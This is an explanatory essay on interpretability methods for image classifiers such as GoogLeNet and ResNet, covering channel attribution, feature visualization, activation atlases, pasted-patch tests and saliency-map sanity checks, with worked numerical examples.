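Reading only the top of the list leaves out less when the contributions are concentrated in a few channels. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured this concentration in ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. It computed each channel's contribution to the highest logit, mostly with a variant of gradient × activation that averages the gradient over ten steps between a baseline and the actual input. In every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations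 were, and the concentration increased with depth. This supports reading only the top of the list, but the small contributions can still matter in total, because 400 channels that contribute 0.01 each add 4 to a logit.

The same study summed each channel's positive and negative contributions across locations separately. In early layers the two sums were strongly correlated, so a channel that raised the logit a lot in some places usually lowered it a lot in others. The correlation weakened with depth. If GoogLeNet behaves similarly, positive and negative contributions cancel much more in the channel totals of its early layers than in those of its late ones.

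### One ear, several classes

A part that supports one class usually supports others. Olah and Satyanarayan's Google blog post describes a floppy ear that raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Suppose two channels have these scores:

| Channel | Labrador retriever | Beagle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain yellow fur | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

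The ear contributes far more to "Labrador retriever" than the fur does. It multiplies the probability of "Labrador retriever" by e^1.5, or about 4.5, relative to a class it doesn't affect, such as "sports car". Relative to "beagle", the ear multiplies that probability by only 1.1, while the fur multiplies it by 2. The ear therefore helps to explain why the network's top class is a floppy-eared dog, and the fur explains why that class is "Labrador retriever" in particular.

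A feature can have a positive score for a class and still make that class less probable relative to another. If pointy ears add 1.2 to "hog" and 1.5 to "German shepherd", they make "hog" less probable relative to "German shepherd". The opening figure of "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" therefore compares two classes directly, using mixed4d channels selected by their attribution to the two, and shows which class each channel favours.

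Even when heatmaps show that the same part matters for many classes, the result needs a comparison. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) suspected that animals' faces mattered more to a classifier than their feet. Their method learns a mask for each photograph, in which low values mark the regions the classifier most depends on. They used 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes, with annotations marking visible eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a 5×5 window around each marked point. By this measure, the eyes were more important than the feet in all 76 classes. The ratio of the average mask value at the feet to that at the eyes was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison, where 1 would mean no difference.

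This is good evidence that the area around the eyes matters. But nearly every animal in the study has eyes, so their presence alone can't distinguish a tiger from a bison. The eyes may mainly raise animal classes above non-animal ones, or the useful evidence may be the stripes around the eyes or the shape of the face. A mask over the region is consistent with all of these explanations. One way to choose between them is to split the score by channel for two competing classes.

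### What it takes to say that dots drive "dalmatian"

The dot channel's score of +2.4 means that if the network responded linearly, the "dalmatian" logit would be 2.4 lower without the channel's activation at that location. This is a weaker claim than saying the feature "drives" the answer, which is how people often describe features with high scores. Two experiments can go beyond this linear estimate, and they test different things.

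One way to check the estimate is to ablate the channel at all 196 locations. Suppose the channel fires only at this location and the "dalmatian" logit is 9.0. If the logit falls to 6.6, the estimate was right, and if it falls only to 8.5, the estimate was far too high. At mixed5b the estimate and the measured fall always agree. A large fall shows that the channel mattered for this photograph, but not that it was responding to dots.

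The other experiment is to add dots to a photograph, for instance to a white dog or a white tablecloth, and see whether the "dalmatian" logit rises. If it does, the added dots affected the logit. A fair test would also add the same amount of black in stripes, in case any strong contrast has the same effect. Even a clean result would not show that the effect went through the dot detectors, because the dots could have acted through dozens of other channels.

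Combining the two shows how much of the dots' effect passes through the channel. Suppose that adding dots raises the "dalmatian" logit by 2.0 in the normal network but by only 0.3 when the dot channel is held at zero. Then most of the effect passes through the channel, and "dots drive 'dalmatian' through this channel" is a reasonable description of what happened in that photograph. This would still not mean that dots determine the network's answer, because dots on a tablecloth might raise the "dalmatian" logit from −3.0 to −0.6 and leave it far below that of the winning class.

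Published ablations mostly measure accuracy over many images. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes one on a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes. Zeroing a single unit that corresponds to snow reduced accuracy on "ski resort" by 9–10%. That is a large effect for one unit, but it implies that the network had plenty of other evidence for ski resorts.

GoogLeNet has a detector for animal heads and necks that face right. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing it caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result supports both the detector's importance and the accuracy of its name. If the channel detected fur instead, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to depend on which way the animal faced.

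### Putting a name to the channel

Each of these experiments assumes that someone has already labeled the channel an ear or dot detector. The simplest way to choose a label is to look at the photographs that activate the channel most strongly. *Learned Features* explains that this is not enough, because if the photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, the channel might respond to the dog or the ball. An ear channel has the same problem, since photographs of hogs' ears usually show their snouts too.

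Olah discusses channel 409 of mixed4b. The photographs that activate it most show dog heads, but it could have been a snout detector with a wide view, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. The feature visualization favours "dog head" because it contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head. Each of these features appears in the visualization because it raised the activation. The photographs then show whether the channel behaves the same way on real images.

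*Curve Detectors*, an article about a family of neurons in InceptionV1, distinguishes two claims that we might make by calling a neuron a curve detector. The causal claim is that the neuron responds to curves and not to something that tends to occur with them. The generality claim is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. For the dot channel, the causal claim is that it responds to dots and not to short white fur, and the generality claim is that it also responds to red dots and large dots. A single feature visualization is decent evidence for the causal claim but very weak evidence for the generality claim.

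In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) apply a stricter standard to the curve detectors. Besides using visualizations and photographs, they test the detectors on drawn curves of varying angle and curvature, and they rotate photographs to check that one detector stops firing as the next one starts. They also examine the detectors' incoming weights and check which later features use the detectors. Finally, they set the weights by hand and largely reproduce the original behaviour. Most of this would be easy to repeat for dots, which anyone can draw in any size or colour, but harder for ears. For dog heads, the team suggests rendering a 3D model from different angles, and says that some of the other tests take a lot of effort for such complex features.

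Most channels have not been studied this closely. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Coverage must have been much lower in the later layers, which contain the ear and snout detectors.

### Channels that respond to unrelated things

Some channels can't be described by a single name. Neuron 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that these don't share some subtle property, because the visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. They call such neurons polysemantic, and suspect that the network spreads features over many neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* includes other examples from the same layer,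 such as a neuron that responds to turtle shells and to fretted instruments. According to the appendix, neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts start to appear at mixed4d, the layer used for the dog and the cat.

A neuron's attribution score does not depend on the name given to the neuron. If neuron 55 fires at the front of a car and has a positive gradient for "tiger cat", its activation times that gradient is a correct linear estimate of what the activation added to "tiger cat". But a reader who sees the score beside a picture of whiskers may wrongly conclude that the network detected a cat's face.

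A channel's name can also omit what suppresses it. "Learned Features" shows two visualizations of channel 484 of mixed4d, made before the ReLU. Wheels activate the channel most strongly, while something that seems to have eyes drives it negative. The ReLU sets negative activations to zero, which makes the attribution zero too. If an eye suppressed this channel and thereby lowered the logit for a kind of car, the channel's score would not include that effect.

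For polysemantic neurons, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggest showing several varied visualizations, or using combinations of neurons that separate the meanings better. They also argue that "features do not need to be flawless detectors" for it to be useful to treat them as detectors, and that a detector's misfires can be interesting in themselves.

The reply works well for an ear detector that sometimes fires on a folded napkin. A reader can look at where the channel fired, see the napkin, and learn something about why the answer was wrong. The reply works less well for neuron 55, because car fronts are one of the things it detects. Calling it a flawed cat detector would wrongly treat its response to a car as an error. A rough name may be enough to suggest an experiment, but it is a poor basis for reporting why the network gave an answer.

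### How far to trust the picture

Feature visualization can mislead even for channels with a single meaning. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who controls the network can make the pictures show anything. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing natural photographs from images produced by the optimisation process. The final units behave normally on photographs, but during visualization each one behaves like a different unit, so the picture for one class shows another. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters for anyone auditing someone else's network, but it is no reason to think that the standard GoogLeNet contains such a circuit.

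Their test of the unmodified network is more relevant here. In each layer, they compared the units activated by the visualization for a class with those activated by photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 matches photographs of the same class and 0 matches photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that a visualization of "crocodile" and a photograph of a crocodile activated units no more similar than photographs of a pizza and a crocodile did. Similarity rose only in the last third.

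An optimised picture can activate a class through different lower-level features than real examples do. Geirhos and colleagues tested only the final class units, and the difference may be smaller for an ear channel in mixed4d, which has fewer layers beneath it. But the picture of an ear comes from the same kind of optimisation, so it may show what activates the channel without showing what real ears have in common.

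They also looked for silent channels, which stay at zero for every photograph in the ImageNet training set. ResNet-50 has 156 of them, and their visualizations look just like those of other channels. Inception-V1 has no silent channels, only 11 silent units. A visualization shows what would activate a channel, but whether the network uses the channel depends on its outgoing connections. Channel attribution includes the effect of these connections through the gradient, which measures it for the photograph at hand. It also gives silent channels a score of zero, because their activation is zero.

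Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what can be predicted from the pictures. Suppose someone knows which image gives an ear channel its highest activation, 10, and which gives it the lowest, 0. If they guess 5 for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than 5. The theorem states that no rule based only on those two images and their activations can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because another function with the same extremes can always take very different values in between. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for the much simpler class of monotonic functions, which never switch between rising and falling.

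This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for arbitrary networks. It doesn't show that the pictures mislead for GoogLeNet's ear channels, which were trained on photographs. Researchers also rarely rely on the picture alone, so the theorem casts most doubt on names based on a single visualization, which is all that a reader of a semantic dictionary sees. Geirhos and colleagues don't regard feature visualization as a dead end. They found preliminary evidence that people understand units better when the gradient changes direction less at the start of the optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36), so some units probably deserve more trust than others.

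### Grouping contributions instead of activations

If single channels are often the wrong unit, one option is to learn better units. The 2025 paper on branch specialization did this for InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each set of activations as a combination of a few learned features. These features may have clearer meanings than channels, but they still describe what the network detected, while an explanation has to identify what affected the answer.

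Melander and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on contributions instead, which is close to the 2018 suggestion of factorizing attributions. For each photograph, the input is a list with one contribution per channel, summed over locations. Each autoencoder learns a set of "modes", which are fixed patterns of channels that tend to contribute together, and describes each photograph with a few of them. Unlike the six groups for the dog and the cat, the modes are the same for every photograph, so they can be used to compare photographs.

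These modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers of ResNet-50, even though they were learned without class labels. Ablation gave the more important evidence. Removing about 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation.

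These results support ranking the ear channel above the fur channel in the "hog" example, even though the ear channel activates more weakly. They don't directly validate the simple product of activation and gradient, which Melander and colleagues describe as prone to noise and replaced with the ten-step version for most of their analyses. The ablations also concern whole classes, so they can't confirm one channel's score in one photograph.

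The modes raise the same question as dots on a tablecloth. Two modes that closely matched "violin" picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. Shiny wood is part of a violin, but hands only often appear with one, so their contribution can be real without being evidence that the network found the instrument. Melander and colleagues also built the modes from positive contributions only, so the fur that counted against "hog" would not appear in any of them.

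## Fireboat, streetcar and a baseball: attribution averaged over many images

Attribution scores for one photograph of a dalmatian are evidence about that photograph only. The dots might matter in one photograph because the dog's head is out of the frame, and hardly matter in another. The claim that GoogLeNet recognises dalmatians by their dots is about the whole class, so it needs scores from many photographs.

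Researchers have grouped the scores by content rather than averaging the heatmaps cell by cell, which would not work because the dog is in a different place in each image. The 2019 activation atlas groups locations where the network detected similar features, and the 2025 Segment Attribution Tables group image regions that have the same name, such as "eyes".

### Building an activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses one million ImageNet training photographs. For each layer of InceptionV1, the procedure is as follows:

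1. Run each photograph through the network and pick one location of the layer at random, avoiding the edges of the grid.
2. Store that location's activations (512 numbers at mixed4c) and its attribution to each of the 1,000 classes, which is activation times gradient, summed over channels.
3. Lay out the million lists of activations on a plane with UMAP, a dimensionality-reduction method.
4. Divide the plane into cells and average the activations within each one.
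5. Make a feature visualization of each average, which becomes the cell's icon. Average the attributions too, and label the icon with the class that has the highest average.

The result is a large map of small pictures, with animal heads in one area and text or fruit in others. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the method on a smaller scale, uses 100,000 activations from mixed4c and a 20 by 20 grid, or about 250 activations per cell on average. It compares activations by the angle between them, so a weak and a strong response to the same mixture of features end up close together on the map. It leaves cells with ten or fewer activations blank, so a feature that appears in only a few photographs can be missing from an atlas.

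### What the average measures

For an atlas cell G that contains n activations, the average attribution to class k is

Ā(G, k) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_c h_i(c) · g_i(c, k),

where i runs over the sampled photographs in the cell, h_i(c) is the activation of channel c at the chosen location, and g_i(c, k) is the gradient of logit k with respect to it.

At mixed5b the gradient is the same in every photograph, so Ā(G, k) equals the attribution of the cell's average activation. At earlier layers the gradient depends on the rest of the photograph, and averaging can hide large effects. Suppose a water channel has an activation of 2 in two photographs, and its gradient for "fireboat" is 0.5 in the one with a boat above the water and −0.4 in the one with a hippopotamus. The contributions are 1.0 and −0.8, which average to only 0.1.

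The average therefore shows which classes a cell tends to support across all the surroundings it appeared in. The researchers warn that in early layers these averages are very small and the top classes "fairly arbitrary", because textures do little to distinguish classes without context. Every cell still gets a label because one of the 1,000 averages has to be the highest. Even at mixed4c, halfway through the network, they call the labels in some areas chaotic.

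The labels also indicate which logits go up rather than what the icons depict. At mixed4c, cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus". ImageNet has very few classes for people, so cells that show people support "hammer", "flute" or "bow tie". These labels are reasonable in that sense, but they don't mean that the network detected a starfish or a flute.

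### Windows, a crane and water

To study a single class, the researchers fade each icon according to its average attribution to that class. Icons that contribute little, or count against the class, become transparent. For "fireboat" at mixed4d, the icons still visible form clusters of windows, cranes and water. The researchers suggest that later layers combine these components into a fireboat.

The window cluster strongly supports "fireboat", but it supports "streetcar" even more. Both vehicles have windows, just as Labradors and beagles both have floppy ears, but windows are probably better evidence for a streetcar, whose side is mostly a row of them, than for a fireboat, where they take up part of a cabin. According to the researchers, the backgrounds are an easy way to tell the two classes apart, since fireboats are on water and streetcars are among buildings. Some invented scores show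 how this could work:

| Feature | Fireboat | Streetcar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Water | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Buildings | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Windows and water together add 1.7 to "fireboat" and 0.7 to "streetcar". Windows and buildings together add 0.6 to "fireboat" and 1.8 to "streetcar". The windows help raise both vehicles above classes such as "starfish", and the background determines which of the two scores higher.

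The averages come mostly from photographs of other things, so they do not establish that GoogLeNet recognises fireboats by their windows, cranes and water. A million images spread over 1,000 classes include roughly 1,000 fireboats, and each contributes one random location, which may be sky. Most of the activations in the window cluster must come from houses, buses and shops. Their average estimates how windows tend to affect the "fireboat" logit, which may differ from how they affect it in a picture of a fireboat. An average over fireboat photographs alone would test the claim better.

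The atlas scores locations one at a time, so it can't show whether windows, a crane and water together raise the network's score for "fireboat" by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers list this among its limits, along with its sensitivity to the layout settings and to the cell size, which can hide features in the averages. They also say atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

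### Pasting a baseball onto a whale

A class activation atlas shows only the activations that matter for one class. Google's blog post on the method, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, includes one for "red fox", with pointy ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and wooded or snowy backgrounds. What appears depends on how the activations are selected. An atlas of "fireboat" would leave out the windows if it kept only activations that support "fireboat" more than any other class, but would include them if it selected activations by the size of their attribution.

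To compare two classes, the researchers arrange the icons from left to right by the difference between their attributions to the two. When they compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", one icon on the shark side looks like a baseball. The same detector at mixed5b supports various kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". The researchers suspect that it responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth.

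If this is right, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should raise the network's score for a shark. They pasted a small one onto a picture of a grey whale, and the top class changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the top class became "baseball". Presumably the rest of the photograph still raised the scores for large sea animals while the ball was small, so "great white shark" needed a much smaller increase than "baseball" to become the top class.

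They tried the same approach on two other pairs of classes:

| Photograph of | Pasted object | Expected answer | Suspected reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | Something round, shiny and metallic, like a steam locomotive | Scuba diver | The same detectors respond to air tanks |
| Grey whale | Baseball | Great white shark | The same detector responds to stitching and to a shark's mouth |
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | Noodles appeared more often with woks in training |

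The noodles are a different kind of error from the other two. Noodles are often in a wok but don't look like one, and OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes them as correlated with the right answer without being its cause. The noodle icons were closer to the middle of the comparison, where the difference in attribution is smaller, and in the single-image example the noodles lowered the original class less than the other objects had. This is some evidence that the averages track the size of an effect, but it comes from only three pairs of classes.

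The researchers then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. In about 2 in 5 images, the patches changed the model's answer to the class the researchers had predicted. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image. This second figure counts an image if any combination of corner and size works, so it is a weaker measure of a patch's typical effect. Noodles in a corner worked 45% of the time, according to OpenAI, and some patches that exploit a shared detector worked up to 93% of the time.

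The researchers caution that some comparisons revealed no such patches, some icons had little or no effect, and they had tested only one model. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work far more reliably than these icons, but the baseball is valuable because a person chose it after looking at the atlas.

### What the patch test adds

An average attribution is a linear estimate, and people can usually find an explanation that fits the icon beside it. The patch test uses the whole network, without a linear approximation, and its result could have contradicted the explanation. Many objects might disturb the classification of a whale, but the researchers predicted specifically which of the 999 other classes would replace it.

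Covering part of the whale could by itself lower the "grey whale" logit. To check for this, the researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which covers the same amount of the photograph but doesn't contain the suspected feature.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) argue for this standard more generally in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They point out that interpretations are easy to produce, and that it is harder to show that one is useful by predicting how natural objects will fool the network. They used an image generator to make patches that cause a chosen error, looked for recognisable objects in the patches, and pasted photographs of those objects into other images. The patches that turned "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles, so they tried a traffic light. In one photograph, adding it changed ResNet50's prediction from "bee"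 with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

They also found that the patches depend on the picture they are pasted into. Turning a traffic light into a fly required different features from turning a bee into a fly. An atlas averages over such differences. When Casper and colleagues tried a method inspired by the atlas on Indian and African elephants, which share most of their features, they found no evidence that it suggested useful objects to paste. The method was their own adaptation, so this result is only indirect evidence about atlases.

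### What it doesn't prove about the original photograph

The test shows how the network responds when someone adds a baseball to the photograph of the whale. It doesn't explain why the network classified the original photograph, which had no baseball, as "grey whale". It also doesn't show that GoogLeNet usually recognises great white sharks by their mouths. The network may recognise most of them by the fin and the water, and use the mouth only when it is open. To find out, researchers would have to edit the mouth out of shark photographs, or set the detector's activations to zero, and measure how far the "great white shark" logit falls.

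It is also uncertain which property of the ball matters. A baseball is white and round as well as stitched, so it might affect the logit through detectors other than the one in the atlas. Pasting in a plain white ball would be a simple way to test whether the stitching matters. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a similar ambiguity in patches that made a redbone look like a vizsla, another brown breed of dog. Several of the patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and inspection alone could not show which of these mattered.

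A changed answer is also a poor measure of an effect's strength. Suppose a patch raises the "great white shark" logit by 2 relative to "grey whale". The answer changes if the whale was ahead by 1.5, but not if it was ahead by 6. Closely related classes therefore make easy targets. The 2022 study searched automatically for natural images that worked as patches, and tried each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes against the five classes that the network most confused it with. Of the 50,000 patches it selected, 6.9% succeeded on at least half of the photographs. When the photographs showed clothing and the target was a traffic-related class, such as "street sign", only 1 patch in 1,000 did. The change in the logit would be more informative than the success rate, because it doesn't depend on how close the two classes were before the patch was added.

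The same search produced working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet examples that Casper and colleagues knew of, including three from the atlas article. Most of the patches had features similar to the originals. The network was a ResNet18, so these errors aren't unique to GoogLeNet, and the training photographs are the most likely common cause. But the search chose from 265,457 images, tested the 300 most promising for each error and kept the best ten. The results therefore show that successful patches exist for ResNet18, but they don't show how well an ordinary baseball or plate of noodles would work.

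### Segment Attribution Tables

An atlas is only as good as the reader's ability to recognise its icons. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, start from named parts of the photograph instead. Their Segment Attribution Tables combine two images of the same size for each photograph: an ordinary saliency map, and a segmentation map that outlines regions such as the eyes, ears and body. The score of region i is its mean saliency,

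ā_i = (1/Z_i) Σ_{x,y} M_i(x, y) · A(x, y),

where A(x, y) is the saliency of a pixel, M_i is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and Z_i is the number of pixels in the region. The table uses the absolute value of this mean. Positive and negative pixels within a region can cancel, and the final number doesn't show whether the region supported the class or counted against it.

Using the mean favours small regions. If the eyes cover 400 pixels with a saliency of 0.010 each, and the body covers 10,000 pixels with 0.001 each, the eyes score ten times higher, but the body has the larger total, 10 against 4. Spatial attribution adds up contributions, so on the same map it would rank the body first. Both rankings are valid, but "the eyes matter most" here means they matter most per pixel.

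Photographs don't all contain the same regions, so Hinns and Martens combine the scores in two ways. Relative aggregation averages over only the photographs in which the program found the region. Absolute aggregation averages over all the photographs and counts a missing region as zero. If a watermark appears in 20 of 100 photographs with a mean saliency of 0.010, its relative score is 0.010 and its absolute score is 0.002. Eyes that score 0.005 in all 100 photographs rank below the watermark in relative aggregation but above it in absolute aggregation. Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding rare cues, and absolute aggregation for describing the class as a whole.

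The researchers applied the tables to VGG16 with 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. ChatGPT suggested twelve characteristic regions for each class, the researchers edited the lists, and a segmentation program found the regions. For Chihuahuas, the highest-ranking regions were all parts of the face, with the eyes first. This agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that animals' eyes mattered more than their feet. Fong and Vedaldi measured how the classifier's output changed when they altered the image, so their finding supports this result more strongly than a second saliency map would.

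### Backgrounds and watermarks

The tables were more revealing for networks that had learned the wrong cues. Hinns and Martens trained a small network on photographs of six actions, each of which took place almost entirely in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls or diving underwater. They trained a second network of the same design with some photographs from other settings mixed in. They examined three actions in both networks, and the person was the most important region in only one of the six cases. The person had more weight in the second network for all three actions, and regions such as rock and water generally had less. They also randomly cropped and flipped the second network's training images, so the added settings may not explain the whole difference.

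In another experiment they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses, with a different share of the zebras marked for each network. The tables clearly ranked the watermark as influential once 15% of the zebras had one. The accuracy gap between marked and unmarked test images stayed small up to a share of 25%, where it was 3.6 percentage points. It eventually reached 50 points, when the network relied on the watermark alone and classified every unmarked zebra as a horse.

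Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal a shortcut before it lowers accuracy much. This is plausible, because a network can use a watermark while the stripes are still enough for the right answer. For the same reason, though, accuracy can't confirm the ranking at 15%. Measuring the zebra logit with and without the watermark would have been a more direct check. The experiment was also easier than an ordinary search for shortcuts, because the researchers knew about the watermark and had put it on the list of regions. The table can't include a cue that the segmentation program doesn't outline.

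### The saliency method underneath

Segment Attribution Tables can be built from any kind of heatmap, so their results depend on which one is used. The Chihuahua results come from Deep Taylor decomposition and the watermark results from LRP-Z, two methods that pass the class score back through the network layer by layer. Hinns and Martens compared six saliency methods on the Chihuahuas and found that the rankings largely agreed. They warn that this agreement can be misleading, because absolute aggregation puts undetected regions last. All six rankings used the same outlines, so a region that the program often missed would rank low in each of them, regardless of the saliency map.

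Saliency methods may also share errors. Hinns and Martens widened every outline by two pixels, partly because importance in the maps tended to be highest at the edges of regions. Averaging over 100 photographs reduces independent random noise about tenfold, but it doesn't reduce an error that occurs in every map. Eyes have strong edges, so a method that mostly traced edges would rank eyes highly even if the network had never learned what a Chihuahua looks like.

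## Randomised networks: does the map depend on what was learned?

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data and no classifier, so its output can't explain a classifier's answer. But Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the output of edge detectors looks strikingly like the maps from some saliency methods, and can even coincide with the features that seem relevant to the class. Someone who sees the outline of a dog in a heatmap for "Labrador retriever" may accept it as an explanation only because a dog is the right answer.

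The researchers therefore replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether its maps changed. If a method produces the same map with learned and random weights, the map can't show what the network learned to use.

### Replacing the learned weights

The main test used Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet to a top-five accuracy of 93.9%. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the logit layer with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. They then did the same to the block beneath it, and continued downwards in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights everywhere else.

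They repeated the test on a small convolutional network and on one without convolutions. These had learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They also compared a trained Inception v4, which estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, with a copy whose weights were all random.

The team used four measures to compare the maps. Two are rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth is a correlation between the directions of the edges in the maps. As a check, the team compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs against random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

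Ignoring the signs of the scores can make a map that changed look unchanged. Suppose three locations score 4, −3 and 1 before randomisation and −4, 3 and 1 afterwards. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if we use absolute values, because the order of the locations stays the same, but −1 if we keep the signs, because the order reverses.

Researchers already disagreed about this before the main study appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper by four of the same researchers, reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that their method does respond to randomisation if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The main study reports comparisons both with and without the signs.

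### Which maps changed

Besides plain gradients, gradient × input and Grad-CAM, the study covered several other methods, including SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU blocks the gradient to any unit whose output was zero. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative gradient to zero at each ReLU.

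| Method | Weights randomised from the top down | Labels shuffled before training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The picture's structure stays visible, but the ranking of the pixels changes | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

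Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map, also fails.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients are harder to judge. With the signs kept, their rank correlations on Inception v3 matched those of the plain gradient, which passed, but their maps still looked like the originals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a photograph of a bird, whose outline stays visible under gradient × input however many layers are random. It also notes that SmoothGrad's map changes a lot but ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector.

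A bug in the 2018 code kept the two guided methods' maps identical when early layers were randomised, so that result needs correcting. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. It may also have affected the X-ray comparison, in which the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks were virtually indistinguishable. The main finding holds up, because when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16 using different code, the guided backpropagation map did not change.

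### Training on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained the small networks until they got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

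The memorising network's maps still looked plausible with guided backpropagation, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps from the last two methods for legitimate explanations.

This test is harder to interpret than the first. The background of an MNIST image is black, so even a network that memorises has to use the strokes of the digit to tell the images apart. A map that marks the digit may therefore be correct for both networks. The networks should differ in which strokes count for or against a class, but an unsigned map can't show that.

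### Why the picture's outline survives

Gradient × input keeps the outline because it multiplies the gradient by the picture itself. On MNIST, the product is zero at every black pixel, so the digit stands out even if the gradients are pure noise. The effect is weaker in photographs. If two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.1 and random gradients of similar size, the product at the brighter pixel will typically be nine times as large.

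Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this without using a network. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by two different sets of random numbers, and the two products of each photograph were similar because the photograph dominated both.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication while randomising an Inception model from the top down. From the third layer onwards, the maps without the multiplication looked random, while those with it did not. Measured by SSIM, the maps without it were about half as similar to the originals as the maps with it. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the top layer was random, so it did not reflect the obvious visual difference between them.

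Multiplication is not the only source of outlines. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3×3 filter w, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient with respect to a pixel is

∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σ_{k,m} a(i + k, j + m) · w(k, m),

where l is the output, k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of clear sky, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Where the sky meets a roof, some values are 1 and others are 0, and the gradient changes. The plain gradient of this network therefore traces edges even when the filter is random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

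### The same product in a hidden layer

Spatial attribution multiplies gradients by activations instead of pixel values. The activations of mixed4d don't depend on the layers above it, so randomising those layers changes the gradients but not the activations.

Suppose the gradients become independent random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. A location's score is then random too, with a standard deviation of

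s · √(Σ_c h(x, y, c)²).

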